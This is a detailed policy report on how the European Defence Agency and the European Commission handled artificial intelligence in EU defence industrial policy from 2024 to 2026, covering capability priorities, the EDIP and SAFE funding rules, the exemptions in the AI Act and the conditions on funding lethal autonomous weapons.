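# Artificial intelligence in EU defence industrial policy, 2024 to 2026, and the role of the European Defence Agency

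## The European Defence Agency and the EU bodies it works with

The European Union has no army or defence ministry. Its 27 member states keep their own forces, write their own military plans and mostly buy their own weapons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Union has pressed them to do more of this together. Between March 2024 and December 2025 it produced a defence industrial strategy, a White Paper on being ready for war by 2030, two roadmaps and a €1.5 billion funding law. In its defence policy, the EU classes artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the "emerging and disruptive technologies", the EU and NATO label for technologies that planners expect to change how wars are fought.

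The two most important bodies here are the European Defence Agency (EDA, or the Agency) and the European Commission. The EDA belongs to the member states, whose defence ministries use it to plan, research and buy together. The Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and manages the EU budget.

### An agency that belongs to defence ministries

The idea of a European defence agency goes back to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, when European governments failed to act. In December 1998 France and Britain agreed at Saint-Malo that the Union should be able to intervene in crises when NATO does not. An EU summit at Thessaloniki in 2003 called for a defence agency, and governments founded it on 12 July 2004 (European Defence Agency, 2024). Articles 42(3) and 45 of the Treaty on European Union provide for the agency. Jiří Šedivý, its chief executive in early 2024, called it the only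 EU agency with a legal basis in that treaty. Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835 sets its statute and working rules. Every member state has belonged since Denmark joined in 2023.

The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, is also Head of the Agency. Josep Borrell held both posts in early 2024, and Kaja Kallas holds them now. A Steering Board makes the Agency's decisions. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the board has one delegate from each participating state and one from the Commission, and it meets at least twice a year at the level of defence ministers. A chief executive, now André Denk, carries out the board's decisions and reports to the Head.

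The Agency can propose and prepare projects, but member states decide whether they go ahead. Nick Witney, its first chief executive, said that the Agency "depends on the decisions made by national capitals". For example, in March 2023 the Agency drew up an arrangement for buying 155mm artillery shells jointly, and all the member states and Norway signed it. By June 2024 ten member states were ordering shells. Eight of them had placed firm orders worth €350 million, and the Agency estimated that suppliers could deliver about €1 billion more.

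The European Defence Agency is also small, though growing. Its *EDA at a glance* (2014) listed fewer than 130 staff and a budget of about €30 million. Borrell put the number of staff at almost 200 in mid-2024. In Agence Europe's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*, Denk put it at 235 for December 2025, with 50 more to come by the end of 2026. The agency's budget tables show €49.4 million of general spending in 2024, of which €39.7 million went on running the organisation and only €9.4 million on operational work. The general budget rose to €56.7 million for 2025 and €68.6 million for 2026. Ad hoc projects, which the participating states fund separately, came to another €270.5 million in 2024.

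### The Commission's powers and money

The treaties leave defence to the member states but give the Commission broad powers over industry, research and the single market, and it has built its defence role on those powers. It runs the European Defence Fund (EDF), which uses the EU budget to fund joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. After 2022 it also took on two emergency schemes, one to raise ammunition production (ASAP) and one to encourage states to buy defence equipment jointly (EDIRPA).

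Chomsky reports in *European Commission approves €1 billion EDF work programme* that the fund has put around €4 billion into 224 projects since 2021. Its 2026 programme is worth €1 billion, nearly fifteen times the Agency's general budget for that year. This comparison somewhat understates the Agency's scale, because the general budget excludes its ad hoc projects. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts defence cohesion, deploying €858m across procurement, new tech* put the combined value of those under way in 2025 at €558 million. The fund and the Agency are both far smaller than the member states' defence budgets, which totalled €290 billion in 2023, according to Borrell.

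### From a military need to an EU project

The Capability Development Plan sets the EU's priorities for military capabilities. The Agency has updated it regularly since 2008 with the member states, the EU Military Committee and the EU Military Staff. Planners consider existing shortfalls, lessons from recent operations, states' existing plans for cooperation, and technological trends. On 14 November 2023, ministers approved the latest list, which contains 22 Capability Development Priorities. The European Defence Agency's *EU Defence Ministers agree to prioritise 22 military capabilities* (2023) presents the list as a baseline for EU-wide defence planning. Fourteen priorities cover land, sea, air, space and cyber, and eight cover enablers such as logistics and medical support. A factsheet from the European Defence Agency (2023) divides the priorities into 69 key areas, one of which is defence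 against drones, including swarms, under integrated air and missile defence.

Two other documents accompany the list. The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda sets directions for joint research, and the Key Strategic Activities map the strengths and weaknesses of European industry in selected sectors.

The Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD) compares national plans and spending and looks for projects that states could share. In the drone case, it might find several ministries about to buy similar radars separately. Despite the review's name, full reports come every second year. Ministers approved the first in November 2020, as Agence Europe's *EU Ministers approve first ever CARD review* reported, and they endorsed joint projects from the latest on 17 November 2026, according to European Defence Agency headlines. The Agency writes the report in coordination with the EU's diplomatic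 service and the Military Staff. In the 2024 edition, the three bodies concluded that national efforts alone would not prepare Europe's armed forces for high-intensity war, even though spending had risen by more than 30% since 2021, according to the European Defence Agency (2024).

States that want to act on a shared gap can then form a project under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for joint military projects that dates from 2017. The Agency, the diplomatic service and the Military Staff together provide PESCO's secretariat. If the project needs research or development, companies and institutes from several countries can apply for EDF money. The Commission has overall responsibility for the fund and adopts its yearly work programme, but has the Agency manage some projects.

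These steps are meant to follow one another, but a state can drop out at any stage. The priorities guide national planning but do not bind states, and a PESCO project does not oblige anyone to buy the product. Borrell's figures from 2024 suggest that states often act alone, since they did only 18% of their defence procurement together. Eurasia Review's *EU Revises Defense Equipment Priorities In Light Of Ukraine War* called the 2023 list hard to implement and much like the 11 priorities of 2018. The comparison with 2018 is fair, but the article is wrong to say that satellite communication, earth observation and surveillance had dropped off the list, because the published version includes all of them.

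### Why the Agency and the Commission rub against each other

Defence ministries decide through the Agency what their forces need, while the Commission writes the programmes that determine what EU money pays for. EU funding may therefore not match military needs. As the Commission's budget grew, ministries had reason to worry that industrial policy would start to determine military priorities.

That worry is clear in the European Defence Agency's *2024 Long-Term Review* (2024), the strategic guidance that ministers gave the Agency. The ministers wrote that ministries "must remain firmly in control" of identifying needs and that the Capability Development Plan is "the only instrument" for setting capability priorities at EU level. They wanted the Agency to be closer to the drafting of the EDF work programme and to act, where appropriate, as "a balancing actor within the EU". Witney said there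 is some irony in the Commission nudging states to cooperate with funds that came from the states themselves.

This is one side's view, and the rivalry is limited. The Commission has a seat on the Agency's Steering Board, and The Brussels Times reported that the Agency supported 42 EDF projects worth more than €300 million in 2025. Witney himself called the fund a success.

The Agency's work overlaps most clearly with the Commission's in innovation. In 2022 defence ministers set up the Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI) inside the Agency to show armed forces new technology and help them try it out. By 2024 HEDI had organised innovation days, prizes and proofs of concept, and ministers wanted it to move on to demonstrators and field experiments if it got the resources. The Commission's EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which is much better funded, works under the EDF and offers start-ups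 and smaller firms special calls for proposals, business coaching, hackathons and a route to investment through the European Investment Fund. In principle the two are complementary, since EUDIS helps a firm develop a product and HEDI puts it in front of soldiers, but in practice a small company with a promising drone has to deal with two EU innovation offices.

The Long-Term Review also raised the Agency's core tasks from three to five. Ministers approved it on 28 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European defence ministers approve long-term EDA review for 2024* (2024), so it came almost three months after the Commission and the High Representative had published their industrial strategy. The five tasks are:

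1. identifying shared military needs and priorities;
2. enabling joint defence research, technology and innovation;
3. harmonising requirements and developing capabilities jointly;
4. combining national demand with a view to joint procurement;
5. representing defence ministries in wider EU policy, from airspace to the regulation of chemicals.

The second and fourth were additions, and the one on procurement was contentious. Etienne de Durand, who led the negotiations for the Agency, said in the European Defence Agency's *EDA steps up as intergovernmental nexus of defence at EU level* (2024) that some states wanted a full procurement agency and others did not. They settled on a modest role. The Agency may buy services and simple off-the-shelf equipment when states ask it to, but for anything complex it does the preparatory work and then hands over to national authorities or specialist bodies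 such as OCCAR, the European armaments organisation.

### AI among the 22 priorities

*The 2023 EU Capability Development Priorities* (European Defence Agency, 2023) includes AI in eight of its 22 priorities as a means to some other military end, but does not list AI as a priority itself.

| Priority | What planners want AI for |
|---|---|
| Land-based precision engagement | More accurate fire, with AI alongside targeting and command systems |
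| Future soldier systems | Equipment that works together, with augmented reality |
| Integrated air and missile defence | Better detection of airborne threats |
| Air transport | Pooling cargo and assigning aircraft at EU level |
| Space services | Analysing satellite images and other earth-observation data |
| Cyber warfare advantage and readiness | "Cognitive superiority" in information warfare |
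| Persistent and resilient C4ISTAR (command, communications, intelligence and surveillance) | Shared awareness of the battlefield and early warning |
| Cohesive and well-trained militaries | Simulating an adversary's moves in training |

Some entries are much more specific than others. Cargo pooling is a definite optimisation problem that someone could build a tool for next year, whereas "cognitive superiority supported by different AI algorithms" could refer to many different things. Several other priorities call for autonomous vehicles or "disruptive technologies" without naming AI, so a count of eight probably understates its place in the plan. However, ministers had agreed no separate goal for military AI, such as the shared data or common testing that the Agency's own specialists had been asking for.

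### The Agency's AI work before March 2024

That work began with vocabulary, because national experts meant different things by "AI" and "deep learning". The Agency proposed a common starting point, and its board approved a blueprint in February 2019. By December 2019 the Agency had a definition, a glossary and a taxonomy, according to its magazine in June 2020. It defined AI as the ability of algorithms to pick "optimal or sub-optimal choices" from a very large set of possibilities to reach a given goal. Strategies for doing this include adapting to changing conditions and learning from the system's own experience, from data that others supply or from data it generates itself.

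This definition is broad. It does not compare AI with human intelligence, and it includes planning software that does not learn, so the Agency treated machine learning as only one part of AI. The taxonomy's three branches cover algorithms, the functions they perform, and supporting matters such as ethics, hardware and learning techniques.

The Agency then looked for military uses and compared national policies. A study it had commissioned found that few member states had a dedicated AI strategy for defence, and identified data management, ethics, certification and standards as areas where they could cooperate. One proposal was a shared "data lake" of anonymised military data. A firm with an algorithm for predicting helicopter faults could test it there instead of negotiating with the manufacturer or an air force, if armed forces were willing to share the data. Ignacio Montiel Sanchez, the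 Agency's project officer for information technology research, said that cooperation was manageable on tactical functions such as automating a vehicle, but got complicated when AI was used for intelligence and high-level decisions, where governments are more guarded.

All this fed into a draft AI action plan, which the Agency expected states to validate by the end of 2020. While preparing the plan, the Agency held an online workshop for more than 230 experts from 20 member states, according to Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence*. The plan took effect. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a paper by experts from industry, universities and ministries, is part of the work under the plan and refers to a proposed second version of it.

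The research projects were small. AIDED (Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices) used AI to recognise mines and improvised bombs and to guide a team of robots in finding a safe path through a dangerous area. According to the European Defence Agency, four organisations from three countries took part, with an EU grant of roughly €1.5 million. They demonstrated the system in Belgium on 7 September 2023. Army Recognition's *EDA monitored Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices project goes forward* reported that damp soil and the robots' own movement disrupted some sensors, heat affected the systems, and navigation was not always precise enough. The Agency monitored the project, but the Commission funded it through the forerunner to the EDF.

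Tests in another Agency study found that AI considerably improved the detection and identification of targets in images, according to Future Forces Forum's *EDA study calls for stronger focus on AI-supported detection & recognition*. The study also recommended work on certification and an EU database of military images for training and testing such systems. The Agency proposed a follow-up project, AIDRIT, to member states.

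By early 2024 the emphasis was moving towards autonomous machines. The Agency's largest research project at the time was on highly autonomous ground combat vehicles. In January 2024 member states approved a non-binding Action Plan on Autonomous Systems, meant to guide joint projects for 15 years. The plan aims for better individual unmanned systems, systems that work together in swarms, and mixed teams of people and machines. AI is one of the technologies it relies on. The Agency's public version, *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems*, lists the Commission among the partners. The Agency said that neither it nor EU armed forces were developing fully autonomous lethal systems.

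### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), largely excludes military AI. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. The exclusion also covers systems not placed on the market or put into service in the Union, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. The same article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

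The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Navigation software that a company sells only to armies is therefore outside the Act, but if the company also sells it to farmers, the civilian product has to comply. This affects much of the industry the EU hopes to draw into defence, because start-ups often develop one product for both markets. The Act sets no requirements on testing, data or human oversight for purely military systems, so any such rules have to come from elsewhere, chiefly the member states.

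## The 2024 industrial strategy and the programme that became law in 2025

The European Commission's *A new European Defence Industrial Strategy* (2024), issued jointly with the High Representative on 5 March 2024, does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "AI", or the usual EU label, "emerging and disruptive technologies". It uses "disruptive technologies" twice, once as a subject for research that could give armed forces "a critical operational advantage" and once in a description of what small firms supply.

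The omission of AI is less striking in context. The 2024 Strategy deals mainly with factories, orders and finance. The EDF already paid for research, and less than four months earlier ministers had approved the 22 Capability Development Priorities, of which eight mention AI. Under the Strategy, the Union is to choose its joint projects from within those priorities. The Strategy's examples for 2035 include air and missile defence and a network of cyber defences, and the 2023 priorities on air defence and cyber warfare both include a need for AI. Joint projects could therefore include AI through those priorities. Still, the 32-page Strategy discusses drones, shells and microchips by name but does not treat AI as an industrial problem in its own right.

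### Drones, dependencies and start-ups

The Strategy comes closest to military AI in a box on drones. It estimates that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 aerial drones a month and producing 40,000. Most were cheap, and many were converted civilian models, but they could destroy far more expensive equipment. EU programmes had funded research on unmanned systems since 2017. The European Commission now wanted the capacity to mass-produce them, and it promised a policy proposal to support production in the EU, possibly jointly with Ukraine. The box does not discuss how drones navigate when their signals are jammed or how they recognise targets, the tasks where AI would matter.

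The 2024 strategy mentions autonomous systems once, in a passage on the EU Observatory of Critical Technologies. The Commission set up the Observatory to find out where Europe depends on foreign suppliers, starting with some semiconductor-based electronic components and "autonomous systems technologies". The Observatory's first report had just gone to member states when the strategy was published, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns AI.

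The third substitute is EUDIS, the Commission's scheme for defence start-ups, with a budget of €2 billion. About €1.46 billion comes from the EDF, and the Commission counted on other public and private sources for the remaining €500 million. Together with HEDI, the Agency's innovation office, EUDIS supports up to 400 start-ups and smaller firms a year. The Strategy added hackathons on problems that Ukrainian forces had met in the field, and an innovation office in Kyiv to connect EU start-ups with Ukraine's industry and army. AI companies could use any of this support, but it is not reserved for them.

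### Why production and joint buying came first

The war in Ukraine had exposed a shortage of military equipment in Europe. European arms makers had sized their factories for peacetime, and governments that needed equipment quickly bought it elsewhere. The European Commission cites an estimate that 78% of member states' defence acquisitions between the start of the full-scale war and June 2023 came from outside the EU, including 63% from the United States. It argues that European firms often deliver as fast as their competitors, but that foreign suppliers can sell from existing stocks.

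Through a concerted effort, European industry had raised its artillery shell production capacity by 50% since the war began, to a million rounds a year, and the Commission expected capacity to reach two million by the end of 2025.

Fragmentation made the shortage worse. Governments are the only buyers of most military equipment, and each tends to order its own version from its own industry. This keeps production runs short and unit costs high, and shells of the same calibre may not be interchangeable between armies. The Strategy proposed combining orders to give companies a reason to expand.

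The Commission took this approach partly because of its legal powers. A plan to make factories more productive fits its role in industry and the single market much better than a plan for military AI would.

The Strategy set three targets:

| Measure | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that member states buy jointly | 18% (2022) | 40% | None |
| Trade between member states, as a share of the EU defence market | 15% | 35% | None |
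| Defence investment that member states spend within the EU | Just over 20% (since 2022) | 50% | 60% |

None of these targets is binding. The Strategy proposes the first to member states and "invites" them to meet the other two. The summary in the European Commission's *First-ever European defence industrial strategy to enhance Europe's readiness and security* (2024) uses firmer wording, listing what EU countries "should" do by 2030, but omits the 60% figure for 2035. There was reason to doubt that the first target in particular would be met, because member states had agreed in 2007 to procure 35% of their equipment jointly and had never reached that share.

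The third target is also hard to measure. In a footnote, the European Commission acknowledges that nobody collects central data on where member states' defence products come from. The 78% figure comes from a think-tank paper, while the pre-war figure of about 60% is based on American trade statistics for 2007 to 2016, so the apparent increase is a rough estimate at best. The Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and the Agency were to develop a proper way to measure this with member states.

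All three targets measure where and how governments buy, so a government could meet every one of them with trucks and ammunition.

### Who chairs the Board

To coordinate this buying, the Strategy proposed a Defence Industrial Readiness Board that would meet in two forms. In the first, member states would compare procurement plans, discuss shared priorities and identify possible joint projects. The Commission and the High Representative, as Head of the Agency, would prepare and co-chair these meetings. In the second, the Board would help carry out EDIP, the new funding programme, and monitor the supply of defence products. The Commission would chair these meetings, and the Agency and the diplomatic service would take part.

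The difference matters because defence ministries and the Commission are rivals. If the Commission chairs government discussions of shortages and production, it gains influence over decisions that ministries regard as theirs. Ministers pressed that point in the Agency's Long-Term Review in May 2024, but the Strategy already contained assurances meant to address it. It describes the defence of territory as primarily a national responsibility, bases the planning work on the existing Capability Development Plan, and states that the Board leaves everyone's roles and responsibilities unchanged.

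These assurances did not settle who would run the second Board, and the final law was more favourable to member states. Recital 108 of the European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) renames it the Defence Security of Supply Board and has the Commission share the chair with the country holding the Council's rotating presidency. The High Representative and the Agency are members, and representatives of the European Parliament attend as observers.

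Other provisions divide power in a similar way. The Council, where governments vote, decides whether to declare a supply crisis. It also chooses the large joint projects known as European Defence Projects of Common Interest, but only when the Commission proposes them. The Commission writes the programme's funding plans, subject to a committee of member states, and can buy equipment for governments that ask it to. The Commission therefore gained real influence over the defence industry, though with more checks than the Strategy had envisaged for the Board.

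### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed EDIP on the same day as the Strategy, to follow the two emergency schemes for ammunition and joint purchasing. The programme took more than 21 months to become law. Parliament's defence and industry committees produced their report on 30 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2025), and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 16 October.

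The full Parliament approved the text on 25 November by 457 votes to 148, with 33 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Industry Programme and framework of measures* (2025). The Council adopted it on 8 December, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text negotiated with European Parliament* (2025) reported. It was signed on 16 December and entered into force on 30 December, according to a parliamentary briefing, *European defence industry programme (EDIP)* (2026).

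In 2024 the European Commission wanted €1.5 billion for European industry and additional money for Ukraine's. The final law kept the total at €1.5 billion but takes €300 million for Ukraine out of it, leaving €1.2 billion for the main programme up to the end of 2027. By comparison, member states spent €240 billion on defence in 2022 alone. The Strategy had called the budget a bridge, "limited in scale", to the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

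In statements attached to its resolution on the law, the European Parliament (2025) agreed with the Council and the Commission that EDIP should have more funding. The three institutions want to add the contributions that non-EU countries pay to take part in SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme. They also want at least €150 million for FAST, a fund offering loans or equity to smaller defence companies.

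The EDIP Regulation bars the programme from paying for the purchase or maintenance of defence products for military purposes. EDIP instead covers costs that make cooperation or expansion easier. For example, if three member states agree to buy a €100 million counter-drone system together and appoint one body to run the purchase, they pay for the system themselves, and EDIP can add a grant of up to €15 million, or €25 million if the deal meets an extra condition, such as including additional units for Ukraine. For a company expanding its production line, the grant can normally cover up to 35% of eligible costs.

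At least 15% of the €1.2 billion must go to joint purchases and at least 30% to industrial expansion. Up to 25% may go to the Projects of Common Interest, which need at least four member states.

### The European-content rule

EDIP limits components from outside the EU and associated countries to 35% of the estimated cost of a product's components. This is often described as a requirement for 65% European content. Associated countries are the non-EU members of the European Economic Area, such as Norway. If a drone's components cost €10,000, up to €3,500 worth could come from elsewhere. Raw materials do not count towards the limit. No components may come from a country that works against the security and defence interests of the EU and its members.

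A cost limit is a poor test of dependence for AI equipment, because the whole system may rely on a cheap chip or software licence. A second rule in Article 10 addresses dependence more directly. Funding recipients, or their contractors where relevant, must be able to change a product's design, including by replacing restricted components, without restrictions from a non-associated country or company. A drone with 90% European parts could fail this test if it relied on foreign targeting software that the manufacturer had no right to alter or remove. This example is an inference from the Regulation's general wording, which does not give software as an example. The Regulation allows a temporary exception for ammunition and missiles, whose makers may have until the end of 2033 to obtain full control of the design.

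In *EDIP takes force*, the law firm Gleiss Lutz expects the new rules to affect companies well outside the traditional arms industry, including car and engineering suppliers.

### Where AI could fit in EDIP

The recitals of the EDIP Regulation and its Articles 1 to 58, which contain the budget, the funding rules and the kinds of project it supports, mention neither AI nor disruptive technologies. An AI project could still qualify in several ways:

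- adapting a civilian product quickly for military use;
- prototyping, testing or demonstrating a new defence product;
- putting into production something that an earlier EU-funded project developed;
- automating a factory that makes defence products.

The third route addresses what the Strategy called the "commercialisation gap". Companies from several countries develop a prototype with EDF money, but the grant ends, their governments want different versions, and nobody places an order. AI research faces the same difficulty. The robots that searched for explosives in the AIDED project, for example, would have needed much more work after their 2023 demonstration before an army could use them routinely.

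The selection criteria give AI no particular advantage. The Commission scores proposals on criteria such as production capacity, resilience, compatibility between forces and reduced dependence on other countries. The general criteria do not include technical novelty, although Projects of Common Interest must strengthen industry's capacity to innovate. The criteria therefore suit a company that plans to build thousands of a finished drone better than a laboratory that has developed a better algorithm.

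### Two different rules on autonomous weapons

EDIP's funding rules address one possible use of AI, in lethal autonomous weapons. Article 10 excludes projects on such weapons if they operate outside "a responsible chain of human command and control" or if nobody could use them in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Article 27 applies the same exclusions to the funding for Ukraine.

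By contrast, the EDF's 2021 regulation bars funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets, as the campaign group Article 36 (2024) notes. The group regards this as a step beyond the European Parliament's earlier resolutions on such weapons because it is binding law.

The EDF test concerns the decision to attack a particular target. The EDIP test, which is arguably easier to satisfy, is whether the system operates within a responsible chain of command. An officer might send a group of armed drones into an area and leave them to choose which vehicles to strike. If nobody could influence those choices, the EDF could not fund the drones' development. Under EDIP, a manufacturer could argue that the officer who launched them and the commanders above formed a responsible chain of command. The manufacturer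 would still have to show that forces could use the drones lawfully, for instance by distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones.

EDIP's rule is broader in another respect, since it covers production and joint purchasing as well as development. But the EU left its central terms open. Article 2 of the EDIP Regulation defines 31 expressions, but "lethal autonomous systems" is not among them. EDIP could therefore help manufacture a weapon that the EDF could not have helped to develop. The EDIP and EDF rules limit only EU funding, and neither stops a member state from developing such weapons with its own money.

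### What the Agency gets to do

The Strategy and the law both give the Agency plenty of work, though the law mostly casts it as an adviser.

| Area | 2024 Strategy | EDIP Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projects | Its Head co-chairs the planning Board, which draws on the Capability Development Plan and CARD | Helps states prepare proposals where necessary and advises the Commission on whether they match agreed priorities |
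| Joint buying | Brings national procurement experts together to share good practice | Can run a purchase if the participating countries appoint it |
| Catalogue of European equipment | Its Head helps the Commission build one, drawing on the Agency's database | The Commission must consult it |
| Standards and certification | Its reference system for standards forms the basis for further work, and it does more on testing and evaluation | Advises on cooperation between national certification authorities |
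| Supply chains | Its Key Strategic Activities inform the monitoring of critical products | Shares its findings, sits on the Board and may join crisis exercises |

Under the Strategy, the Agency would also talk to banks about lending to defence companies, represent the sector's interests on chemicals and airspace rules, and exchange information on standards with Ukraine. Through HEDI, it would explain to innovators what soldiers need and advise the Commission on hackathons.

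Testing and evaluation is probably the most useful of these tasks for AI, since the AI Act excludes purely military systems. But in the Strategy, this task was meant for ordinary equipment, so that companies would not have to certify the same product again in each country. It did not require the Agency to develop tests for AI.

The power to run joint purchases, which looks like the Agency's largest gain in the law, may change little in practice because ministers had limited the Agency to simple purchases in the Long-Term Review. EDIP makes the Agency eligible for a bigger role but does not oblige any government to give it one.

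### The first calls in 2026

Grosswald's *EDIP* (2024), an article updated in March 2026, dates the first procurement calls to the first quarter of 2026. The European Commission has since proposed five Projects of Common Interest and allocated €325 million to them. This slightly exceeds the legal limit for such projects, which is a quarter of the €1.2 billion core budget, so the excess presumably comes from additional contributions or transfers.

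The amount of EDIP money that goes to AI depends on the work programmes and on which proposals win funding. The Commission adopts the work programmes after consulting the committee of member states. The budget article sets minimum shares for joint buying and industrial expansion, but none for AI.

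## AI in the March 2025 White Paper

The European Commission and High Representative Kaja Kallas issued the *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* on 19 March 2025. It mentions AI eleven times in 22 pages, while the 2024 Strategy did not mention it. AI also appears in the title of one of the White Paper's seven priority areas, whereas none of the 22 priorities of 2023 was about AI itself.

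Most changes in the intervening year had little to do with AI. The war in Ukraine continued, and the European Commission estimated that Russia spent 40% of its federal budget on defence in 2024. The Commission expected Russia to outspend all the member states combined in 2025, after adjusting for lower Russian prices. The 2030 target date reflects the time Russia might need to rebuild its offensive forces, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. American protection also looked less certain. The Commission wrote that the United States believed it was "over-committed in Europe" and wanted to reduce its role.

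The European Commission had requested reports from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, on competitiveness, and from Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, on preparing for war and other crises. Both reports found that member states wasted money by developing weapons separately. The Commission added that low and scattered national spending on innovation was holding back disruptive technologies.

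### One-seventh of the priorities, and eight words

AI first appears in the White Paper's chapter on threats. The European Commission describes a global technology race and names AI, quantum, biotech, robotics and hypersonics as foundations of economic growth and military power. It sees a conflict between these two aims, because companies profit from spreading a technology widely while governments want to restrict access to sensitive technology. The White Paper does not explain how to resolve this conflict.

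The seven priority areas come next:

- air and missile defence;
- artillery systems, including long-range missiles;
- ammunition and missiles;
- drones and counter-drone systems;
- military mobility, meaning the routes and permits for moving troops across Europe;
- AI, quantum, cyber and electronic warfare;
- strategic enablers, such as transport aircraft and satellites, and the protection of critical infrastructure.

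The White Paper's entry on AI, quantum, cyber and electronic warfare is about a hundred words long. Only eight of those words concern AI, and they also cover quantum: "defence applications using military AI and quantum computing". For electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, the entry sets the aims of protecting European forces' use of the spectrum and denying it to an opponent. For cyber, it proposes a voluntary scheme to support offensive capabilities. But it does not specify what AI should be used for, such as finding targets, sorting intelligence or planning supply convoys.

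The entry on drones may matter more for AI in practice, because it covers vehicles that can "operate autonomously using advanced software and sensors", a fair description of military AI.

Erik Stijnman, a Dutch army officer, criticised this treatment in *ReArm Europe* (2025), a short paper for Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. He argued that the EU had no workable short-term strategy for military AI, and that listing AI as one of seven capabilities missed its main use, which is to connect the other six. He pointed to Ukraine, where small AI models on drones work with DELTA, a cloud-based system for sharing battlefield data. Before 2022, Ukrainian forces needed 12 to 48 hours to identify and engage a new target; by 2025, they needed 3 to 15 minutes. Stijnman wanted the EU to start by connecting the weapons it already has, with the Agency coordinating, because much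 of the newly ordered equipment will arrive after 2030.

The Ukrainian figures do not show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from the network. Stijnman's timetable also looks dated because it left generative AI until after 2030. Küsters and Conradie's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* says large language models are already part of military workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. But Stijnman's criticism of the White Paper is well supported. The 2023 priorities named uses for AI in both air defence and precision fire, while the White Paper's entries on air defence and artillery name none.

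### "Robot weapons" and a promised roadmap

The White Paper's longest passage on AI is about disruptive innovation. The European Commission wrote that ground robots were already scouting, carrying supplies and taking part in assaults, while AI-powered military robots were still at an early stage. It saw "ample opportunity for Europe to excel in robot weapons" and in the software to run them, but thought Europe had very little time to do so because rivals were investing heavily.

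The White Paper gives no figures for the size of this opportunity or for the rivals' lead. The European Defence Agency's paper on trustworthy AI, completed a few months earlier, was more cautious about the technology. It described AI as still lacking fundamental military abilities, such as driving a land vehicle from A to B through natural terrain without GPS.

The proposed remedies are mostly general. The European Commission wanted a higher share of defence spending to go to research and technology, but did not suggest a percentage. It promised that the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, and a planned TechEU Scale-up Fund would invest in dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Investment Bank intended to double its yearly defence-related investment to €2 billion. The examples of what that money would fund include drones, space, cybersecurity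 and quantum technologies, but not AI.

The White Paper's firmest commitment on AI is the European Armament Technological Roadmap, which the EU was to present in 2025. The roadmap was meant to draw EU, national and private investment into advanced dual-use technology, starting with AI and quantum. This is the only place where the White Paper puts AI ahead of other military needs. However, the European Commission gave the roadmap no budget or list of projects and did not specify which EU body would write it. Two defence roadmaps followed before the end of 2025, but neither had that name.

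### Why AI faces stricter rules under SAFE

The White Paper accompanied a spending plan, ReArm Europe, that the Commission hoped would bring defence investment to at least €800 billion over four years. Most of this would be national money, which looser EU budget rules would allow governments to spend. The EU's own contribution is Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends member states up to €150 billion for defence equipment. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* established SAFE on 27 May 2025. At least two countries generally have to buy together. The Regulation reserves no share of the loans for AI.

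SAFE divides equipment into two categories:

| | Category one | Category two |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Ammunition, artillery, ground combat equipment, small drones, cyber, military mobility | AI, electronic warfare, air and missile defence, larger drones, warships, space assets |
| Components from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Ukraine | At most 35% of component costs | At most 35% of component costs |
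| Control over the design | No special rule | The contractor must be free to change the design without foreign restrictions |

The last row describes what the industry calls design authority, which includes the legal right to remove or replace restricted components. Without it, an army may own equipment but need another country's permission to alter its software. EDIP has a similar rule on design authority, but SAFE applies its rule only to category two. The Council of the European Union justified the stricter treatment of that category on the grounds that the underlying technologies are scarce in Europe and difficult to replace on a large scale.

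If a contractor built a program for two armies to sort drone footage using an American company's AI model, the licence might forbid retraining the model or using it to select targets. The contractor would then need at least the right to replace the model. Suppliers do impose such limits. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* reports that the American company Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Regulation does not discuss AI models, so it is uncertain how the Commission would judge such a licence.

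The Regulation does not define artificial intelligence either, so the classification of some products is unclear. A small attack drone that uses AI to recognise targets belongs in category one as a small drone, but arguably also in category two as an AI product. If governments classify it as a drone, they can borrow money for it without securing control of its design, even though the targeting software may be the part for which they depend most on a foreign supplier.

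### What the Agency was asked to do

The Agency contributed to the White Paper, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). On the day of publication it put out a short statement, the European Defence Agency's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030*, which offered help to member states and did not mention AI. The White Paper and SAFE gave it these tasks:

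| Task | Condition | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Combine national demand and prepare large joint purchases over several years | Governments must choose to work through the Agency | None stated |
| Run several experimentation campaigns at once through HEDI, its innovation office | "With increased funding" | Close, since the proposal is part of the passage on disruptive technology |
| Advise the Commission's dialogue with the defence industry on regulatory obstacles | The Commission asks "as appropriate" | None stated |
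| Help the Commission identify critical raw materials and components | None | Indirect, since chips are the example |
| Widen Ukraine's part in its activities, including HEDI | Member states must give it a mandate | Indirect, through Ukraine's expertise in AI and drones |
| Help the Commission check national plans for SAFE loans | The Commission asks "where appropriate" | Only if a plan includes AI |

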